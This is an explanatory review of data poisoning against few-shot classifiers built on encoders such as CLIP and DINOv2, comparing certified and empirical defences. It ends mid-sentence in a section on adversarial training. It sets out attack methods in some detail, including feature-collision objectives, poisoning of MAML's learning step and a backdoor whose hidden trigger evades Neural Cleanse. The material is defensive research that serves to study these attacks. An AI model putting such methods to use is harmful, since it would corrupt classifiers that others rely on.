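# Certified robustness of few-shot classifiers against data poisoning, and the limits of empirical defences

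## What are a few-shot classifier, a poisoning attack and a certified defence?

A few-shot classifier sorts inputs into classes using only a few labelled examples of each class. For example, a bird club might have five photographs of each of five species and want software to name the species in a new photograph. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters one or more of the labelled examples so that the classifier built from them gives wrong answers. A certified defence is a way of building the classifier that comes with a proof that an attacker who alters up to a stated number of examples, in any way, cannot change the answer on a particular input.

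NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning is a greater problem for few-shot classifiers because they use so few examples that each one strongly affects the result.

The few labelled examples form the support set, and each is a support sample. A task with C classes and K support samples per class is a C-way K-shot task. The bird club's task is 5-way 5-shot, so its support set has 25 photographs. The new photograph is the test input.

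### From a picture to a prediction

An ordinary image classifier trained on only 25 photographs would "severely overfit", as Snell, Swersky and Zemel warned in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). It would learn incidental details of those photographs and do badly on new ones. Few-shot methods therefore rely mostly on an encoder, a model already trained on other data. The encoder takes an input and returns a fixed-length list of numbers, called the feature vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. A good encoder puts inputs of the same kind close together and far from inputs of other kinds.

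Two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, come up often in this literature. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the Internet, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images. CLIP also has a text encoder that maps words into the same space as images, so that one can measure how close a photograph is to the name of a class. For documents, one can use a text-only encoder. In *FCert*, the first certified defence for few-shot classifiers, Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) used text encoders from Google and OpenAI to sort newsgroup posts by topic. The classifier works only with the feature vectors that the encoder produces, so it can handle images and text in the same way. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that the user does not retrain it.

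The simplest classifier on top of an encoder is ProtoNet, short for the prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues. It averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns the test input to the class whose average is nearest. If $g$ is the encoder and $x_i^c$ is the $i$-th support sample of class $c$, the average (or prototype) of the class is

$$e_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i^c)$$

and the prediction is the class $c$ with the smallest distance between $g(x_{test})$ and $e_c$. Snell and colleagues trained their own encoder by rehearsing many small tasks of this sort. On 5-way tasks with small colour photographs, where guessing would score 20%, ProtoNet was right 49% of the time with one support sample per class and 68% of the time with five. Later work mostly keeps the nearest-average rule and swaps in a much larger encoder.

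Linear probing, the other standard choice, gives each class a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, scores each class as $w_c \cdot g(x_{test}) + b_c$, and predicts the class with the highest score. An optimiser adjusts the weights and offsets to fit the labels of the support set.

ProtoNet with squared Euclidean distance is a linear classifier, as is linear probing. Expanding the square and dropping the term that is the same for every class gives a linear score with $w_c = 2e_c$ and $b_c = -e_c \cdot e_c$. ProtoNet computes its weights directly from the class averages, whereas linear probing learns them by optimization. In both methods, a few support samples determine the boundary between the classes.

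### One altered sample out of five

As a toy example, suppose the encoder returns a single number, and the task is to tell cats from dogs with five support samples of each. The encoder maps the dogs to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2, and the cats to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which average 8. The test input is a dog that the encoder maps to 4.5. This is 2.5 from the dog average and 3.5 from the cat average, so ProtoNet correctly classifies it as a dog.

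Now an attacker alters the cat picture at 10 so that the encoder places it at 4.5, the same position as the test input. The cat average falls from 8 to 6.9. The test input is now 2.4 from the cat average and still 2.5 from the dog average, so ProtoNet classifies it as a cat. The attacker did not change the test input or the dog pictures, and the altered sample lies within the range of the clean ones.

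If the class instead had 50,000 cat pictures, with 10,000 at each of the same five positions, the same alteration to one picture would move the average by 5.5 divided by 50,000, or about 0.0001, and would not change the prediction. To change it this way, the attacker would have to alter 9,091 pictures. That is about 18% of the class, close to the one in five that sufficed before. Few-shot classifiers are therefore fragile because a fifth of the class can be a single picture, rather than because they tolerate a smaller share of bad data.

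How much poisoning a prediction can withstand depends on the test input. The example slightly overstates the attacker's power because its test input, at 4.5, was already close to the boundary. For a dog at 1, the attacker would have to move a single cat by more than 30 units to bring the cat average close enough, which would put that cat far outside the range of the clean data.

### What the attacker knows and may change

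A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which is a list of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

Some poisoning attacks aim to change the prediction on a particular test input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data so that the model approves their loan. Other attacks may aim to make the classifier less accurate overall.

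Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every clean support sample, the classification method and its settings, and all the encoder's parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but a certified defence proven to hold against this attacker also holds against one who knows less.

Wang and colleagues also let the attacker change the chosen samples in any way, including by swapping the picture, changing the label, or both. Other work often limits the attacker more. Some allows changes only to labels, while a clean-label attack alters the picture and leaves a label that still looks correct. Wang and colleagues impose one restriction: every class must still have K samples after the attack. This seems fair, because the user assembles the support set and can check how many samples each class has.

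The poisoning size T limits how many samples the attacker may alter, and it can be counted in two ways. Under a per-class budget, which Wang and colleagues call an Individual Attack, the attacker may alter T samples in every class. Under a total budget, which they call a Group Attack, the attacker may alter T samples in the whole support set. In the bird club's task, T = 2 means ten altered photographs out of 25 under the per-class budget and two out of 25 under the total budget. A result for T = 2 is therefore much stronger under the per-class budget, so it is worth checking which budget a figure uses. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses the total budget.

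Some threat models limit the attacker to a few samples per class. In *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020), the attacker replaces the entire support set of one class with doctored images. These still look like the class to a person, and the classifier treats them as similar to one another, but it misclassifies most genuine images of the class. A defence that relies on clean samples in each class cannot protect the attacked class, which has none.

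In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, the attacker cannot alter the encoder, which comes from a party the user trusts, or the test input. Tampering with the test input is a different attack, called evasion. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, using "evasion" for perturbing the image to be classified and "poisoning" for perturbing the support images.

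The usual explanation for how an attacker could reach the support samples is that users collect them from strangers. Wang and colleagues imagine a user who downloads a few images per class from the Internet, and Lai and colleagues point to data from open and possibly untrustworthy sources. NIST gives a more concrete case from malware detection, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file to a platform that collects threats, and anti-virus tools then label it. The attacker controls the file but not its label, which is the clean-label setting.

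If the club's own members took the 25 photographs and kept them on their own computer, there is no attacker to defend against. Wang and colleagues concede this for small support sets from a trusted source, though the safety comes from the source rather than the small size. They report that a user looking through 25 downloaded pictures would find it very hard to pick out the bad ones when the attack is clean-label, since a poisoned picture of a cat still looks like a cat.

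### Surviving attacks and proving a limit

Suppose the user of the cat-and-dog classifier defends it with a filter that discards any support sample more than 2.2 from the median of its class. No clean sample is more than 2 from its class median, so the filter removes nothing when there is no attack. When the class is poisoned, the filter removes the altered cat at 4.5, which is 2.5 from the poisoned class's median of 7. The four remaining cats average 7.5, and the classifier again labels the test input a dog.

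This filter is an empirical defence, meaning that the evidence for it is its measured success against particular attacks. So far it has been tested only against the attack that prompted it. If the attacker instead moves the dog at 4 to 50, then without the filter the dog average would rise to 11.2 and the test input would be classified as a cat. The filter removes the sample at 50, so the answer stays "dog". This second attack is an unseen attack, because the user neither designed the filter for it nor tuned the filter on it, and the attacker did not take the filter into account.

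The filter stops both attacks, but an attacker who has read the code knows the threshold and places the altered cat at 4.85 instead of 4.5. The altered cat is now 2.15 from the median, so the filter keeps it and the cat average drops to 6.97. The test input is then 2.47 from the cat average and 2.5 from the dog average, so the classifier answers "cat". This is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as an attack constructed after the defence "has been completely specified", using knowledge of the defence and subject only to the threat model.

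Unseen and adaptive attacks test different things, although the defender planned for neither. An unseen attack finds a gap in the defence only by luck, so withstanding many of them shows that the defence was not tuned too narrowly to the attacks its designers had in mind. An adaptive attacker searches for the gap deliberately. The user learned nothing about the space between 4.5 and 4.85 from the filter's comfortable pass against unseen attacks.

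A certified defence has to rule out every such space at once. Write $D$ for the clean support set, $\mathcal{B}(D,T)$ for the collection of all support sets that an attacker could produce from it with poisoning size T, and $M(x_{test}; D)$ for the prediction. The defence certifies the prediction at T if it can prove that

$$M(x_{test}; D) = M(x_{test}; D_p) \quad \text{for every } D_p \in \mathcal{B}(D,T).$$

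The collection includes adaptive attacks and unseen attacks, even those nobody has thought of yet. The certified poisoning size of that test input is the largest T for which the proof holds. The filter has no certificate at T = 1 for the dog at 4.5, because the cat at 4.85 is a counterexample.

A defence that has survived every attack tried on it has been shown to resist only those attacks. Each attack picks one poisoned support set for each test input, and the worst set may be one that nobody tried. Wang and colleagues explain this using bounds. A classifier's accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on the accuracy a proof could guarantee, since the worst attack does at least as much damage. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier both gets right and can certify at a given T, and it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size. More testing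 can reduce the upper bound but cannot establish a lower bound.

A defence's record of surviving attacks is also likely to overstate its strength. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that researchers have adapted existing attacks to existing defences, so these attacks may well fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, which indicate how the output changes as the input changes. A defence that scrambles the gradients will stop such attacks without making any harmful input less harmful. The guide concludes that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient".

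Even results against adaptive attacks should be interpreted with care. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although their designers had tried to attack them adaptively. All thirteen were defences against evasion, so the result does not transfer directly to poisoned support sets. The same reasoning still applies to poisoning, and NIST observes of both kinds of defence that new ones often appear very powerful and then quickly turn out to lack robustness to attacks their designers had not foreseen.

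A survival record still has some value. NIST regards attacks by people with little or no knowledge of the system as the most practical kind, and a user who worries mainly about these might reasonably be content with a filter that stops them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* disagrees, and argues that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. It is hard to side wholly with either view without knowing who the attackers are, how many attacks people have tested, and how hard they tried to make them work.

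## How much harm can a few poisoned support samples do?

When researchers altered one to ten of the 25 support samples in a 5-way 5-shot task, accuracy fell by as little as less than one percentage point and as much as 47 points. The damage grows with the number of altered samples. It is much smaller when the classes are easy to tell apart, or when the attacker has to use a different encoder from the victim's.

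The attacks described here date from 2018 to 2024, and most of the classifiers they broke used networks far smaller than CLIP or DINOv2. The reported accuracy figures therefore describe an older generation of classifiers. The attack methods are less dated, because they need only an encoder through which the attacker can compute gradients.

### Feature collision

In the toy example, the attacker moved a cat picture from 10 to 4.5, exactly where the encoder had put the test input. Shafahi and colleagues introduced this kind of attack, called feature collision, in 2018. The attacker chooses the wrong answer they want, takes a clean support sample of that class, and searches for a small change to the picture that gives it almost the same feature vector as the test input. If $l$ is the wrong class and $x^l$ the clean sample, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

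$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \|g(x^l+\delta) - g(x_{test})\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

as Wang and colleagues restate it. The first term is the distance between the two feature vectors. The second is the size of the change to the picture, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping it small. This is a clean-label attack, for which the attacker needs the encoder and a copy of the test input.

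A short calculation gives the effect on ProtoNet. Suppose the attacker alters T of the K samples in the wrong class and every collision is exact. If $m$ is the average feature vector of the samples left untouched and $e_l'$ is the new class average, then

$$\|g(x_{test}) - e_l'\| = \frac{K-T}{K}\,\|g(x_{test}) - m\|.$$

With five samples per class, one collision leaves the wrong class's average four fifths as far from the test input as the average of the four untouched samples. In the toy example, the untouched cats average 7.5, which is 3 away from the dog at 4.5. Four fifths of 3 is 2.4, the distance found earlier.

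An attacker who could place a feature vector anywhere would have a stronger attack on ProtoNet than feature collision. They would put the vector far beyond the test input, where it would shift the average further. But a real encoder might not produce such a vector for an image that still looks like a cat.

Wang and colleagues ran an extended version against ProtoNet and linear probing, with CLIP and DINOv2 as encoders, on bird photographs and two general image collections. Each setting had 20 random tasks with one test input per class, so a 5-way result rests on 100 test inputs. They set $\lambda$ to zero, which lets the attacker change the picture by any amount. Under the total budget, they used all T alterations on the wrong class whose average was already nearest to the test input. Under the per-class budget, they made T collisions in every wrong class and also corrupted the correct one.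 For ProtoNet, they searched for an image whose feature vector was as far as possible from the test input's and put T copies of it in the correct class. For linear probing, they put pictures of another class under the correct class's label, which a user might well notice.

Both classifiers could tolerate only a small number of altered samples. This is evidence that few-shot classifiers remain vulnerable to poisoning even with modern encoders, although the attacker made no effort to hide the attack.

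### Attacks on the learning step

Feature collision targets a single test input. In *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to make a classifier perform badly on the whole task without seeing any of its test inputs. They mainly attacked MAML, which trains a network on many small tasks until it can learn a new one from a few steps of gradient descent on a new support set. Those steps change the whole network, whereas a frozen encoder stays fixed.

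The attacker's objective is to find the poisoned support set $D_p$ that leaves the network with the largest possible error after it has learned from that set:

$$\max_{D_p} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\phi'),\,y\big), \qquad \phi' = f_\theta(D_p).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the learning procedure, $\phi'$ is the weights it produces, $F$ is the resulting classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error on one example. The sum runs over the clean support set $D$, which stands in for the test inputs that the attacker cannot see. The attacker may alter at most $T$ samples and change each pixel by at most a fixed amount.

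The attacker computes the changes by backpropagating through the fine-tuning steps, so each pixel change reflects how the network will learn from it. The attacker then uses a greedy search to choose which samples to alter, trying every support sample, keeping the one that does the most damage, and then looking for the best second sample to add.

Xu, Li and colleagues tested this on 5-way 5-shot tasks from two datasets. On mini-ImageNet, a set of small colour photographs, they changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, they allowed changes of up to 30% of the full range. For mini-ImageNet, they kept only tasks where the clean classifier scored above 55%, which raises the starting accuracy a little. The table gives MAML's average accuracy in per cent after one or ten fine-tuning steps.

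| Altered samples out of 25 | Mini-ImageNet, 1 step | Mini-ImageNet, 10 steps | Omniglot, 1 step | Omniglot, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 56.6 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 93.3 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 40.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 62.4 |

Altering a single photograph lowered accuracy on mini-ImageNet by 10 to 15 points. With ten altered photographs and one fine-tuning step, MAML scored below the 20% expected from guessing. On Omniglot, altering one character lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, even though the pixel limit was almost ten times looser, probably because the characters are easy to tell apart and most test inputs therefore lie far from the decision boundary. Random noise of the same size as the alterations lowered accuracy by about one point at most, even when added to ten samples, so the damage comes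 from the direction of the changes rather than their size.

In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make the classifier fail on one class. When the attacker altered all five samples of that class within the pixel limit, MAML recognised only around 10% of the class's test inputs. The attacker could also damage a class by altering only the samples of a different class. This worked on MAML and on SNAIL, a network that processes the support set and the test input as one sequence, but it had hardly any effect on ProtoNet. This is because altering the dog pictures moves only the dog average, so ProtoNet starts to misclassify a cat picture only if the dog average moves closer to that picture than the cat average is.

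The certificate of Wang and colleagues relies on most of each class being clean, so with five samples per class it can cover at most two altered samples in any class. The attacks in the table that alter one or two samples always stay within that limit. Those that alter five or ten stay within it only if the attacker spreads the alterations across classes, and the greedy search is free to concentrate them. The attack that replaces all five samples of one class exceeds the limit.

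### When the attacker does not have the victim's encoder

All of these attackers had an exact copy of the model they were attacking. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* examines attacks made without one. The target was Simple CNAPs, which applies a ProtoNet-style rule to the output of an encoder. A small auxiliary network adapts the encoder to each task by rescaling its intermediate outputs based on the support set.

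Oldewage and colleagues compared two ways of producing the poisoned images. In adversarial support poisoning, the attacker optimises all the altered images together, following the gradient through the adjustment step, to maximise the error on a set of labelled test inputs. The attack then has to work on new test inputs from the same task. In the swap attack, the attacker uses ordinary evasion, altering images one at a time so that the finished classifier gets them wrong, and then puts them into the support set. The swap attack takes less computation because it ignores how the classifier learns, and one would expect it to be weaker for the same reason.

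When the attacker had a copy of the victim's model, the swap attack was weaker than the joint attack. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets in which the number of classes and samples varies and a support set can contain up to 500 images. The attacker altered 20% of the samples in every class, which for K = 5 would be one per class, and changed each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. On bird photographs, the joint attack cut accuracy from 71.4% to 8.9%, while the swap attack cut it to 50.6%. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 14.8% under the joint attack and 42.8% under the swap. Accuracy on handwritten digits again fell less, from 90.3% to 68.9% under the joint attack and 85.8% under the swap.

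The joint attack lost its advantage when the victim used a different encoder, which had the same architecture and training data but lacked the task-specific rescaling. The results below are for small photographs from CIFAR-100, with half the support set altered.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder the attacker used | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| A second, similar encoder | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |

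The one-point gap in the bottom row is within the margin of error. In each of four further transfer tests on ImageNet photographs, the swap attack did 3 to 6 points more harm than the joint attack.

These transfer results also required large changes to the images. The attacker in the table could change each pixel by 30% of the brightness range. Oldewage and colleagues describe changes of this size as mostly imperceptible, but they are nearly ten times the limit that Xu, Li and colleagues used for photographs. When the attacker altered the entire support set by this amount, the second encoder's accuracy fell from 39.1% to about 10%, so the attack does transfer if no clean samples remain to dilute it. When the attacker altered only 20% of the set, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 51.7% under the joint attack and 48.4% under the swap.

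Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations. The joint attack might be overfitting to the attacker's model, or the attacker's and victim's models might have different decision boundaries. Relabelling the support images with the victim's predictions before computing the attack improved transfer, and the joint attack then cut accuracy from 43.9% to 19.2%, although relabelling helped the swap attack nearly as much. They also tried adding randomness to the attacker's encoder, rotating the clean samples during the computation, and starting the joint attack from a swap-style solution, but these gave the joint attack no clear lead over the swap attack.

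They found this somewhat reassuring, since attackers rarely have access to the inner workings of the model they are attacking. That assumption is much weaker for a classifier built on CLIP or DINOv2. Anyone can download those encoders, so an attacker only has to guess which one the victim chose. An encoder that runs on a company's servers and returns only feature vectors, like the text encoders mentioned earlier, keeps more of its inner workings hidden from an attacker.

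### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the support set and later adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to a test input. The attacker wants the classifier to assign triggered inputs to a chosen target class but behave normally on inputs without the trigger. Judging the attack therefore requires both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs assigned to the target class, and the accuracy on clean inputs. In a 5-way task, the attack success rate would be about 20% by chance.

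*Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) begins by testing seven existing backdoor methods on 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet, most of which did badly. The four that could be run against ProtoNet succeeded 17% to 21% of the time, no better than chance, and clean accuracy dropped from 69.9% to about 50% or less. With so few samples, the classifier tended to learn either the trigger or the real classes, but not both. Several methods also relied on wrong labels or visible patches, which are easy to notice when a class has only five pictures.

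Their own attack gets round this in two stages. In the first, the attacker designs a trigger patch that moves an image's feature vector as far as possible from where it was. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels on images of 84 by 84. In the second, the attacker makes faint changes to the support samples, up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, so that no patch appears in the support set at all. The changes to samples of the target class pull their feature vectors towards those of triggered images. If $f$ is the encoder, $x$ a sample of the target class, $x^{*}$ the same picture with the patch on it, and $d$ the cosine distance, the attacker minimises

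$$d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x^{*})\big) + \lambda_1\, d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big).$$

The second term keeps the altered sample close to its original position, which preserves accuracy on clean inputs. The attack instead alters samples of the other classes to push them away from the triggered region, and it leaves all the labels correct.

This attack alters all 25 support samples. It had a success rate of 89.1% against Baseline++, which fits a linear layer to a pre-trained encoder much as linear probing does, and reduced its clean accuracy from 71.4% to 65.5%. The success rate against MAML was 81.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.6%. The success rate was lowest against ProtoNet, at 60.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 69.9% to 61.6%.

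Liu and colleagues also tried altering only part of the support set of Baseline++. The attack had a success rate of 54.0% when it altered only the five samples of the target class, and 73.8% when it altered only the 20 samples of the other classes. Even the smaller attack alters every sample of one class, so a certificate that depends on a clean majority in each class gives no guarantee against it. The attacker also alters the test input, which the threat model of Wang and colleagues does not allow.

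The attack worked even better with CLIP's image encoders. Its success rate was 81.8% on one of the four encoders, 94.4% on another, and more than 99% on the two that use the newer transformer architecture, where clean accuracy was above 95%. The suggested explanation is that a good encoder puts normal images in tight groups, which leaves plenty of empty space for the trigger to move an image into. If that is right, a better encoder should make a backdoor easier to plant, even though it should also make ordinary test inputs harder to push over a boundary, as the Omniglot results suggest.

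The attack depends on knowing the encoder. When the attacker prepared a support set with one small network and used it against another, the success rate was around 20%, no better than chance. Preparing the set with several networks at once raised the rate to just over 40%.

Three tests against existing defences gave the user little reassurance:

- Further training on clean images for ten rounds left the success rate above 80% when the images were the clean originals of the support set, and at 77.5% when they came from another dataset. The first case is a little odd, since a user who had the clean originals could build a new classifier from them.
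- Changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of the images lowered the success rate by about one point at most.
- Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for a pattern capable of sending inputs to a single class, flags a classifier when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The backdoored classifier scored 0.67. A classifier poisoned with a visible patch and wrong labels scored over 4.

These defences were designed for classifiers with much larger training sets, so the tests are better evidence of how well such defences transfer to few-shot classifiers than of how well defences designed for few-shot classifiers would work.

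### Some test inputs are much easier targets than others

Every accuracy figure so far is an average over many tasks and test inputs. When one altered photograph lowers MAML's accuracy from 66.5% to 56.6%, the classification of about one test input in ten changes from right to wrong, but the average does not show which ones changed or how hard it would have been to change the others.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, show how much such averages can hide. They studied ordinary supervised learning on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Their main attack, gradient matching, alters training images so that training on them pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer on one test image. They altered 1% of the training set and tried to make the model misclassify each of 100 plane photographs as each of the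 nine other classes, with eight attempts each.

The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time in 59% of the 900 combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17%. A random sample of targets includes both easy and hard cases.

The useful part is that one can partly predict the difficulty from clean training runs, without attacking anything. The main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of the time that the model gets the test image right while it is still learning. Over $M$ training runs from different random starting points, with a check after each of $N$ passes through the data,

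$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of checks at which the model gets the image right}}{M \times N}.$$

On CIFAR-10 this meant 100 runs of 40 passes each. An image that the model gets right early and keeps getting right is probably farther from a decision boundary than one whose predicted label keeps changing. For the planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 highest-scoring images and 94% of the time on the 50 lowest-scoring. A user who does not know the correct label can instead count how often the model makes its most frequent prediction.

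The finished model's confidence can't replace the score as a measure of how vulnerable an image is. In a test of attacks meant to make the model classify planes as birds, the attack succeeded on about 90% of a group of lower-scoring images, even though the model's average confidence on them was 99.99%. It succeeded on 47% of the high-scoring group, where confidence was slightly lower.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. Xu, Zhang and colleagues estimate this difficulty with the poisoning distance, which is how large a single gradient step from the clean model's weights towards the wrong label must be before the model gives that label. They also calculate a minimum share of poisoned data, below which training could not settle on the weights reached by that step. For ships, the wrong class that was hardest to induce had an average distance of 0.119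 and an attack success rate of 67%, while the easiest had 0.085 and 93%. For horses, the order of the distances did not match the order of difficulty.

The experiment closest to a few-shot classifier used a frozen encoder and a linear layer fitted to 250 images per class. With 1% of the data altered, feature collision succeeded on 28% of the low-scoring targets and 1% of the high-scoring ones. Bullseye Polytope, a newer attack that aims the average of several altered images at the target, succeeded on 95% and 50%, respectively. So feature collision can change a 5-shot prediction with a single image, but it is rather weak once each class has a few hundred images.

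These scores identify the extremes better than they rank the targets in between. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, the correlation between score and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. The scores failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one comparison, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the high-scoring targets and 25% of the low-scoring ones, the reverse of the prediction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images, 500 per class. Few-shot tasks have far fewer, but their encoder has already done most of the learning, so it is unclear whether the scores would work there.

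They conclude that researchers should test attacks on the hardest targets, because an attack that works only on easy ones is less of a threat than its average success rate suggests. This makes sense for judging attacks, but a defender has more reason to worry about the easy targets. The loan applicant mentioned earlier has to attack one particular target, however hard it is, but an attacker who wants any harmful mistake can pick the input closest to a boundary. For that input, the average success rate understates the attacker's chance of success.

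ProtoNet only averages feature vectors, so it has no training passes to count, but the formula above gives the difficulty of a collision directly. In the toy example, one exact collision changes the predicted class of the dog at 4.5. The dog at 1 keeps its predicted class after three collisions, and a fourth produces only a tie, because both class averages are then exactly 1 away. The attacker would have to alter all five cats to change that dog's predicted class.

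## What do empirical defences look for, and how do they fare against attacks they were not built for?

An empirical defence usually relies on a trait that altered samples share and clean samples lack, such as a faint pixel pattern that smoothing removes or a feature vector that lies far from the rest of its class. An attack that doesn't produce this trait gets past the defence.

A detector made for support sets separated poisoned classes from clean ones almost perfectly when its designers tested it against two kinds of attack. There is much more evidence on ordinary classifiers, and it is less favourable. One group tested 13 defences on ImageNet-1K, and only one both stopped the backdoor and kept the classifier accurate.

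### A detector for poisoned support sets

*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* proposes a detector for the attack described earlier, in which the attacker replaces every support sample of one class. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) tests the detector more widely. The attacker knows the classifier's weights, its architecture and the support set, and makes only small changes to each picture. The attacker resamples the other classes and the test inputs at every step of the optimisation so that the poisoned samples work in any task that includes the class.

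An obvious check is to hold out one of the five samples and see whether the classifier can label it correctly from the other four. Poisoned sets pass this check more often than clean ones. On mini-ImageNet, ProtoNet classified the held-out sample correctly 68% of the time when the set was clean and 99.9% when it was poisoned. The altered samples closely resemble one another in feature space.

The detector therefore adds a filter, and works as follows:

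1. Split the five support samples of a class at random into four auxiliary support samples and one held-out sample.
2. Run the four through a filter that smooths or redraws each picture.
3. Classify the held-out sample twice, once using the original four and once using the filtered four.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class scores, and flag the class if the total exceeds a threshold.

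If $S_{aux}$ is the four auxiliary samples, $q$ the held-out one, $r$ the filter and $h$ the function that returns the classifier's scores, the total is

$$U_{adv} = \| h(r(S_{aux}), q) - h(S_{aux}, q) \|_1.$$

The detector relies on the attacker's changes being fragile. Filtering removes the fine pattern from the four auxiliary samples but leaves it in the held-out one, so samples that used to match no longer do, and the scores shift. Filtering has little effect on how the classifier processes clean images, so their scores hardly change.

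The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An ordinary autoencoder detected poisoned sets poorly because it reproduced the look of the images without preserving their feature vectors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained it further to reproduce both, using only clean images from classes that did not appear in the tests.

The two attacks tested were PGD and CW-SGD. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's error, while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit, here 12 of 255 brightness levels. CW-SGD, a variant of an attack by Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed limit but penalises large changes. Both were tested on three classifiers with small encoders: ProtoNet; RelationNet, which learns its own measure of similarity; and CAN, which compares images using an attention mechanism.

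The table gives each filter's detection score (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned set gets a higher total than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers the three classifiers on two datasets, mini-ImageNet and bird photographs.

| Filter | PGD | CW-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that preserves features | 0.997–0.999 | 0.942–0.999 |
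| Median of neighbouring pixels | 0.983–0.998 | 0.899–0.986 |
| Redrawing random pixels to match their neighbours | 0.756–0.999 | 0.520–0.983 |
| Adding random noise | 0.657–0.998 | 0.007–0.902 |
| Reducing the number of brightness levels | 0.057–0.939 | 0.261–0.999 |

The autoencoder also did well against weaker versions of both attacks. The performance of the less reliable filters can depend heavily on the attack. With CAN on mini-ImageNet, the noise filter scored 0.657 against PGD and 0.007 against CW-SGD. Flagging low totals instead of high ones would turn 0.007 into a nearly perfect score but do worse than chance against PGD, so a user would have to know in advance which attack was coming.

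The size of the score change matters more than whether the predicted class changes. Tan and colleagues also tried a version that counts how often the held-out sample is misclassified. For RelationNet on mini-ImageNet under PGD, that version scored 0.451 with the autoencoder, compared with 0.999 for the original.

No attack in these tests was designed with the detector in mind, so the results don't show how it would perform against adaptive attackers. The autoencoder never trained on poisoned samples, but its designers chose it after seeing an ordinary autoencoder fail to detect them, which weakens the results as evidence about unseen attacks. Testing it on an attack that played no part in that choice would be more informative.

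Most of the tests also used attacks that altered all five samples of a class. When the attacker altered only one, detection got worse, though Tan and colleagues still call it reasonable. A random split has a one-in-five chance of holding out the altered sample, which leaves the filter only clean images to process. Averaging over all five splits should help. Tan and colleagues add that altering one sample also does less damage. That is true of an attack on a whole class, but it is less reassuring for an attack on a single test input, where one feature collision can be enough.

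Some poisoned samples contain no fragile pattern. For example, an attacker can label an unedited photograph of a dog as "cat". The filter then has nothing to remove, so there is little reason to expect a large change in the score. Wang and colleagues' threat model allows this attack.

The number of false alarms a user gets depends on the threshold, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that it will be low. The 2020 paper suggests choosing the threshold from clean support sets, for example so that 5% of them raise an alarm. A user who checks every class of a clean 5-way task would then get at least one false alarm in about 23% of tasks, assuming the alarms are independent. An alarm also leaves the user without a usable class, since the detector does not identify which samples to keep. The method cannot run with only one sample per class, because it needs to split each class's samples.

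### Adversarial training and distillation

Adversarial training prepares a network for attack by training it on altered inputs. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, adapted it for networks that rehearse many small tasks. Their method, adversarial querying, builds a classifier from each task's clean support set, alters the task's test inputs to make the error as large as possible, and then adjusts the network to reduce that error. In the notation used earlier for attacks on the learning step, the objective is

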